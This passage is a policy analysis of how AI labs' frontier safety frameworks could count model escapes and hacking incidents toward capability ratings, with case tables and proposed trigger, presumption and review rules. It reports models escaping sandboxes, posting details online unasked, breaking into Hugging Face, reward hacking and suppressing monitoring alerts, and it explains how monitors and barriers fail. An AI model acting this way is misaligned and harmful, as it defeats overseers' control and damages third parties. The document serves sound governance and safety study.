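Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the AI safety group Palisade Research, criticised OpenAI for pausing Astra late. OpenAI explained the August measures by saying that the test results were only a few days old. An OpenAI spokesperson said Astra's release was delayed because the company had paused everything after Hugging Face, then taken extra time to make sure the launch was safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*).

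"Everything" seems exaggerated. In its 1 September announcement, OpenAI wrote that after the break-in it had paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra. On 28 August, four days before it rated Astra Critical, it restarted a large run under new safety and security requirements.

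If OpenAI had presumed after the break-in that models of similar ability were Critical, it could have applied the stricter rules to Astra from about 21 July, 17 days before it announced them. The practical difference would have been smaller, because the two-week pause covered part of Astra's training during that time. But the presumption would also have applied to any work on Astra that the pause left out.

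The criticism is harder to answer for early July. OpenAI knew by 6 July that agents had taken over its package service, and it resumed hacking tests the next day. It hasn't said when it first had a version of Astra ready for the tests that caused alarm in August. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether the company was slow to test Astra or acted as soon as it had the evidence.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind since July

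Axios noted in August that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed models that hacked real systems during pre-release testing. In Irregular's tests, the connection was already open, so neither company had an escape to count from those tests.

Anthropic attributed the incidents first to a faulty harness and later to its models' recklessness. Neither explanation concerned hacking skill, which fits Anthropic's policy, since it has no hacking threshold. The incidents could more naturally have affected Anthropic's alignment risk ratings, but the company isn't known to have changed any because of them.

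Anthropic gave a low severity rating to one escape, in which Mythos 5.1 got out of an outside tester's sandbox. A severity rating mostly reflects the harm done, so it can't replace a rating of the model. An escape that harms nobody may still require great skill, and a careless model can do serious damage through an open connection with very little skill.

Meta's framework requires that a model could uniquely enable a severe outcome before it is rated Critical. If Irregular is right that Muse Spark 1.1's attack was unsophisticated, the attack would be weak evidence that the model meets that standard. Meta isn't known to have published a new assessment of the model after the incident.

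Google DeepMind wasn't among the companies Axios named. Its framework allows an incident to count towards an alert threshold, but no public case seems to show how the company would apply that rule.

### The cases compared

The table shows only what each developer has made public. An incident may have influenced a rating more than the public record shows, for example through the full report that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group receives.

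| Model | What happened | Published rating | Is the event among the reasons for the rating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Worked around a broken test using software left open by mistake | Low in cybersecurity | No, OpenAI reported it as reward hacking |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Escaped when asked, then posted details online unasked | Very low alignment risk, but higher than before | Anthropic discussed it in the alignment assessment |
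| OpenAI's long-horizon model | Got past its sandbox and posted to GitHub | None known | No rating to explain; the event led to a pause and new safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Agents, at least one running another model, took over an internal service before the final system card | High in cybersecurity | No |
| OpenAI's internal research model | Led the Hugging Face break-in | None known | No rating to explain; OpenAI locked the model away |
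| Astra | Took no part in the break-in | Critical in cybersecurity | No, OpenAI used the break-in for safeguards and alignment tests |
| Claude models in Irregular's tests | Attacked real systems through an open connection | No change known | No new rating to explain |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Attacked a real company through an open connection | No new assessment known | No new rating to explain |

In these cases, developers cited planned tests when they rated hacking ability, and cited incidents when they explained pauses, safeguards or a model's conduct. This doesn't show that any of them has a rule against counting escapes. Several of the events involved an open connection or an easy step, and Astra was not involved in the break-in.

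The long-horizon model and the internal research model are the hardest to explain this way, because both got past working barriers OpenAI had put up. They are also the two models for which OpenAI has published no rating. No lab has therefore publicly compared a skilled, unrequested escape with a capability threshold and explained why the model did or didn't meet it.

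## Rules a framework could adopt for incidents

A framework could specify in advance how an escape affects a model's rating. Few published proposals address this directly. After the July break-in, Bailey's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (2026) called for standards on how government and industry should identify and act on incidents, but did not propose a rule for ratings. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest. Under the Code, a near miss can reopen a risk assessment, but the developer decides the resulting tier.

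The main options are an automatic trigger, a presumption that the lab must rebut by a deadline, and case-by-case weighing. The table gives one workable version of each.

| | Automatic trigger | Presumption with a deadline | Case-by-case weighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Security staff confirm the event, and nobody judges the model's ability | A safety group or outside panel judges the lab's rebuttal | The lab's safety group and leadership |
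| On what evidence? | Logs showing what the model reached | The state of the barrier, comparisons with weaker models, controlled reruns | Anything the deciders think relevant |
| What stops meanwhile? | Everything the higher rating prohibits | Everything the higher rating prohibits, except tests needed for the rebuttal | Whatever leadership chooses |
| What lets work resume? | Safeguards that meet the higher standard | Those safeguards or a successful rebuttal | Leadership's judgment that the risk is acceptable |

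### Choices inside each rule

An automatic trigger needs a precise definition of the event that sets it off. If any containment failure counts, staff can apply the rule quickly, but it will also cover models that only used an open connection. If only escapes count, someone first has to decide whether the barrier was working, which brings back much of the judgment the rule was meant to remove.

The framework also has to say which threshold the model is treated as having reached. Getting out of a carelessly configured container is poor evidence of Critical hacking ability, so a lab might reserve Critical for escapes that used previously unknown flaws. If the lab can later cancel the higher rating by showing that the event was harmless, the automatic trigger only creates a presumption that the model reached the threshold.

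A presumption needs a list of acceptable rebuttals. The lab could show that the barrier had already failed, that a model known to be below the threshold can do the same thing, or that the escaped model fails on copies of the same targets despite serious elicitation. Showing that the escaped model fails requires running it, so the rule has to allow some tests under tighter containment. The higher rating should stand until the lab has made its case, because otherwise missing the deadline would have no consequence.

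OpenAI's record suggests that a month is a reasonable deadline for judging a model's ability. The company took 25 days to go from saying "we cannot rule out" a Critical rating for Astra to making a final decision. It published its technical report on the July break-in 38 days after its monitoring flagged the attack on its own systems. Staff should need only a few days to establish whether a network connection was open, provided they kept the logs.

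Weighing incidents case by case is closest to what labs do now. It can work well when the staff involved understand the incident and are willing to act on it. OpenAI paused access to its long-horizon model after seeing kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed, without waiting for a threshold to require it. But leadership can also leave the question of the model's rating unanswered, as far as the public can tell.

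### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI already presumes that alerts about critical security boundaries are real. Under the system it described in August, if the monitor detects a likely violation of such a boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The August rule reverses the burden of proof from June, when on-call staff let a run continue after a security alert. Under that rule, uncertainty would have been a reason to stop the run.

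A later incident shows that people can miss such a deadline. On 20 September, an agent doing a training task sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in the network settings. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took 2.5 hours to stop the work, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If the 30-minute rule applied to that alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

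OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November and summarised in the same report, describes a stricter rule for research. If the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, it pages security staff and the work stops automatically. OpenAI can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function.

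OpenAI therefore uses an automatic trigger or a presumption to stop a run, but case-by-case judgment to rate a model. This difference makes sense because wrongly stopping a run may delay work by a few hours, while wrongly rating a model Critical could hold up its development for weeks. The framework could still link the two decisions by requiring staff to open a capability review the same day if they can't dismiss an alert about a crossed boundary.

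### An open network connection

A rule that automatically raised a model's capability rating after every containment failure would produce many false alarms. It would have raised the rating of the agent that questioned a chatbot in September, and of Kimi K3 for copying public files. Irregular's faulty test environment could have raised the ratings of models from several companies at once, although the attacks that followed used basic techniques. After a few such cases, staff and outsiders would probably stop taking the higher rating seriously.

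A trigger that covered only escapes would avoid these false alarms, because in those cases no working barrier stood in the model's way. But it could miss a dangerous ability that a model showed once it was online. For example, a model might use an open connection and then find unknown flaws in a well-defended company's systems. That would be strong evidence of hacking ability, even though the model had not escaped.

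Under a presumption, the lab could use its network logs to show that getting online took no skill, but it would still have to account for what the model did next. This would be quick for Kimi K3, but for Anthropic's Mythos 5, investigators would have to examine a much longer series of actions before they could call the hacking basic. A false alarm would restrict work for a few days in an easy case and perhaps a few weeks in a hard one.

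Weighing each incident individually would probably leave the rating unchanged in all of these cases, which seems right on the public evidence. With this approach, staff could still miss a skilled attack if they found the open connection, repaired it and did not investigate further.

### A chain of unknown flaws

OpenAI found on 5 July that agents had taken over its package service. An automatic trigger would have halted development of any model known to be involved, before the next hacking tests. The internal research model later led the attack on Hugging Face, so halting that model alone would probably have prevented most of the attack.

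The trigger might also have produced a false alarm. Sol's agents mostly reused what others had found, and an automatic rule that covered every model in the test would have raised Sol's rating too. Even for the internal model, nobody has published enough evidence to show whether a Critical rating would have been correct.

A presumption would have stopped the same tests on 5 July but allowed OpenAI to contest the rating afterwards. OpenAI could quickly have tried to clear Sol by showing which model took each step. Clearing the internal model would have been harder because the barrier had been working and no comparison with weaker models was available. With a 30-day deadline, the internal model would have been rated Critical by default on 4 August unless OpenAI had convincingly rebutted the presumption. The rule could still miss a dangerous model if the reviewers accepted a weak rebuttal, such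 as a rerun in which the model had poor tools.

Under case-by-case weighing, OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing two days later. This was a missed escape, whatever the correct rating.

These rules should take effect when staff or software observe a specific event, such as the creation of an unauthorised administrator account or a connection to a forbidden network, so that the model is idle while people debate the cause. The rules would not have helped if staff first had to call the incident an "escape", because OpenAI treated the takeover as an infrastructure problem.

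### Illustration: the cost of false alarms and misses

Suppose a lab detects 20 containment failures in a year, and in three of them the model is above the threshold. A wrongly raised rating stops work for two weeks. Under the presumption, the lab needs three days to clear a harmless case. It clears 15 of the 17 harmless cases in time, fails to clear the other two, and wrongly clears one dangerous model. Under case-by-case weighing, staff recognise only one of the three dangerous models and raise no ratings by mistake.

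| Rule | False alarms | Missed models | Days of work lost to harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | 17 | 0 | 17 × 14 = 238 |
| Presumption | 2 | 1 | (15 × 3) + (2 × 14) = 73 |
| Case-by-case weighing | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With these invented figures, the presumption is better than case-by-case weighing if missing one dangerous model is worse than losing 73 days of work. The automatic trigger is better than the presumption only if missing one is worse than losing 165 days. Someone who thinks a missed model could lead to a catastrophe might accept that loss.

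Better classification would greatly reduce the time lost. If 14 of the 17 harmless cases were open connections and the automatic trigger covered only escapes, the lab would lose 42 days instead of 238. But staff would have to classify every case correctly, knowing that calling something an escape could stop their colleagues' work.

### What counting incidents could discourage

If an escape can halt a model's development, people at the lab have a reason not to look for one. They could keep fewer logs, give outside investigators a narrower scope, or describe what happened less clearly.

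Investigators feel some of this pressure too. Wijk and colleagues disclosed that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They wrote that such considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their findings. METR depends on companies for access, so this conflict would exist even without a rule about ratings, but it would be greater if a finding could stop a company's most important project.

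The legal risk is already substantial. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Bonta calls the company a public nuisance and wants a court to make it change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state also alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law and seeks civil penalties (Lecher, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*).

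Bonta's suit uses some of OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including an October report that agents the company used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and pointed to the detailed reports it had published. Other labs may conclude that they should publish less. Bailey wrote that the AI laws of California, Illinois and New York wouldn't have required a report of the July incident, so the public may depend on voluntary disclosure in similar cases.

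But secrecy also carries legal risk. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, including about dozens of other incidents. Separately, 15 states demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A lab can't count on keeping an escape private when its model has broken into someone else's systems. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI did.

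Counting incidents could also make testing less demanding. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment in the autumn, and reports findings on escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. A lab would do less of this useful work if every successful attack automatically raised a model's rating and stopped its development.

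Labs could register break-out tests beforehand, stating the model, the targets and the permitted actions. A successful break-out would then count as a capability evaluation result, but anything the model did outside those limits would still count as an incident. Registration must come first because a lab could otherwise describe an embarrassing escape as a test later.

### What ignoring incidents rewards

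A lab that never counts escapes has the opposite incentive. If events labelled bugs get a quick repair and events labelled escapes get weeks of review, staff under pressure will tend to call an event a bug. They can often do so honestly, because most escapes also involve some mistake by the testers. In July, for example, the unsolvable tasks were a real fault, and so was a shared service that let agents communicate.

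Poor records help such a lab, because outsiders can't easily show that a barrier was working if nobody logged the connections it refused. One of the main advantages of a presumption is that the lab has to prove its case, so missing records count against it. An automatic trigger gives the lab less reason to keep records, because evidence of an escape can only hurt it and evidence about the cause can't help it.

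Under OpenAI's disclosure policy, the Safety Advisory Group settles staff disagreements about whether to publish an incident, 日本時事新聞 reports. The same group recommends capability ratings. Its members may use both powers well, but if they decide an escape is unimportant, the public may never see the evidence needed to dispute the rating.

### Independent classification

One remedy is to let someone outside the lab decide whether an event was an escape, while the lab still decides the model's rating. The outsider would need a few facts about the barrier, the steps the model took and the instructions it was given. This is less work than rating the model, and they could do much of it from logs.

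The July inquiry gives some idea of the time required. Wijk and colleagues arrived at OpenAI eight days after its announcement for a planned two-day visit. OpenAI invited them back twice, first to clarify how it had assembled the data and then to give them a more complete set of transcripts. They praised the company for sharing so much, but a classifier with a deadline of a few days wouldn't have a week to arrange access.

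Assessors who already work inside the company could start sooner. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Goodfire and Transluce develop methods for studying models' behaviour and inner workings. The assessors evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. A framework could also have them classify incidents and give them the right to see the raw logs from the first day.

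Working inside the company also makes it harder for an assessor to stay independent. An assessor who wants to keep the role has a reason to avoid a finding that delays a release. Wijk and colleagues had a similar worry about future access. Fixed terms would help, as would a rule that the lab can't end an assessment while an incident is open. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to support independent assessments, so public funding might be another way to reduce the assessor's dependence on the lab.

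The White House has given outside auditors a role as well. On 29 September, six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an AI safety accord, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary commitments. In December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed that the companies would hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026). They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

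An auditor mainly checks whether a company did what it promised, and a company that weighs incidents case by case has promised very little. The auditor might confirm that the Safety Advisory Group discussed an escape, but couldn't say that the group reached the wrong kind of decision. With a presumption, the auditor could check when the time limit began, what work continued and whether the lab met its deadline. The control standards due in January would be a natural place for such a rule, although the accord isn't binding.

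### Protected reports of near misses

Aviation offers a way to learn from mistakes without punishing the people who report them. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report safety problems to a programme that NASA runs for the aviation regulator, and NASA removes their names from the reports. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the regulator will generally not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

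A similar scheme for AI could protect labs and their employees when they promptly report a near miss. If OpenAI had reported its near miss of 8 May to a body shared by several labs, the other labs might have checked their own package services, and OpenAI might have heard about similar attempts elsewhere. The July break-in wouldn't qualify for protection, since it harmed another company.

The protection for reporting an incident should cover penalties but not the model's rating. An aviation regulator can excuse a pilot and still require repairs to the aircraft. Similarly, a lab could avoid a fine but still have to reassess its model. If reporting a near miss kept it out of the risk determination, labs would have another way to ignore the evidence.

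The comparison with aviation is limited because the aviation scheme mainly protects individuals, while the largest legal risks in AI fall on companies that may have profited from taking them. Labs also can't grant themselves immunity from a state attorney general. A legislature would have to decide whether the extra information was worth giving up some power to punish, and it might reasonably exclude companies that had ignored earlier warnings.

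### Conditions for resuming work

A rule that stops work also needs published conditions for restarting it. As a critic pointed out in July, OpenAI's condition for resuming work on a Critical model is circular unless the company defines a Critical standard of safeguards. OpenAI set out some security requirements in August. It described the safeguards for Astra on 1 September, in the same announcement that declared them sufficient, so outsiders had no time to question the standard before OpenAI applied it.

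OpenAI could reply that it can't write exact conditions for failures it hasn't seen. After the July break-in, it examined each paused workload separately and restored only those it judged safe, starting with a more limited way of running code. It also gave safety work priority when moving Astra's workloads to more secure systems. A fixed checklist could have delayed harmless or useful work along with the dangerous runs.

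A lab could publish minimum conditions for resuming tests after an incident and add others for each case. It could require staff to identify the cause, repair the barrier, show that the monitor would now catch the same behaviour, and record a decision on the model's rating. OpenAI had met only some of these conditions when it resumed hacking tests on 7 July.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that a lab should have enough time to meet a safety bar instead of observing a fixed delay. This fits both the automatic trigger and the presumption, as long as the bar is set before the pause begins. A scheme by the researchers Alaga and Schuett would set a higher bar for resuming work than for pausing it, so that work on a model near the threshold doesn't stop and start repeatedly. But the scheme doesn't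 define adequate safeguards for each capability.

OpenAI's latest proposal leaves a similar gap. The company wants all labs to show that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each agreed capability threshold, starting with a check on how well people can monitor the model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that how a lab would pass that check is still undecided.

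Labs could quantify at least one condition, the strength of a repaired sandbox. Suppose testers tell a model at least as capable as the escaped one to break out, and it fails in 300 independent runs. Its true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. If the lab then ran 20,000 agents that all tried to escape, as many as 200 might succeed. To be equally confident of at most one expected escape, the lab would need about 60,000 attempts without a success.

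Few labs could carry out that many long runs, but a second barrier would reduce the number they need. After the September incident, OpenAI added blocks to two independent layers of its network. If each of two barriers has a 1% failure rate and they fail independently, a model gets past both about once in 10,000 attempts. But agents that share discoveries, or a single flaw that affects both barriers, could make a joint failure much more likely. A framework should therefore require testers to attack the barriers together before work resumes, with as many cooperating agents as the lab plans to run.
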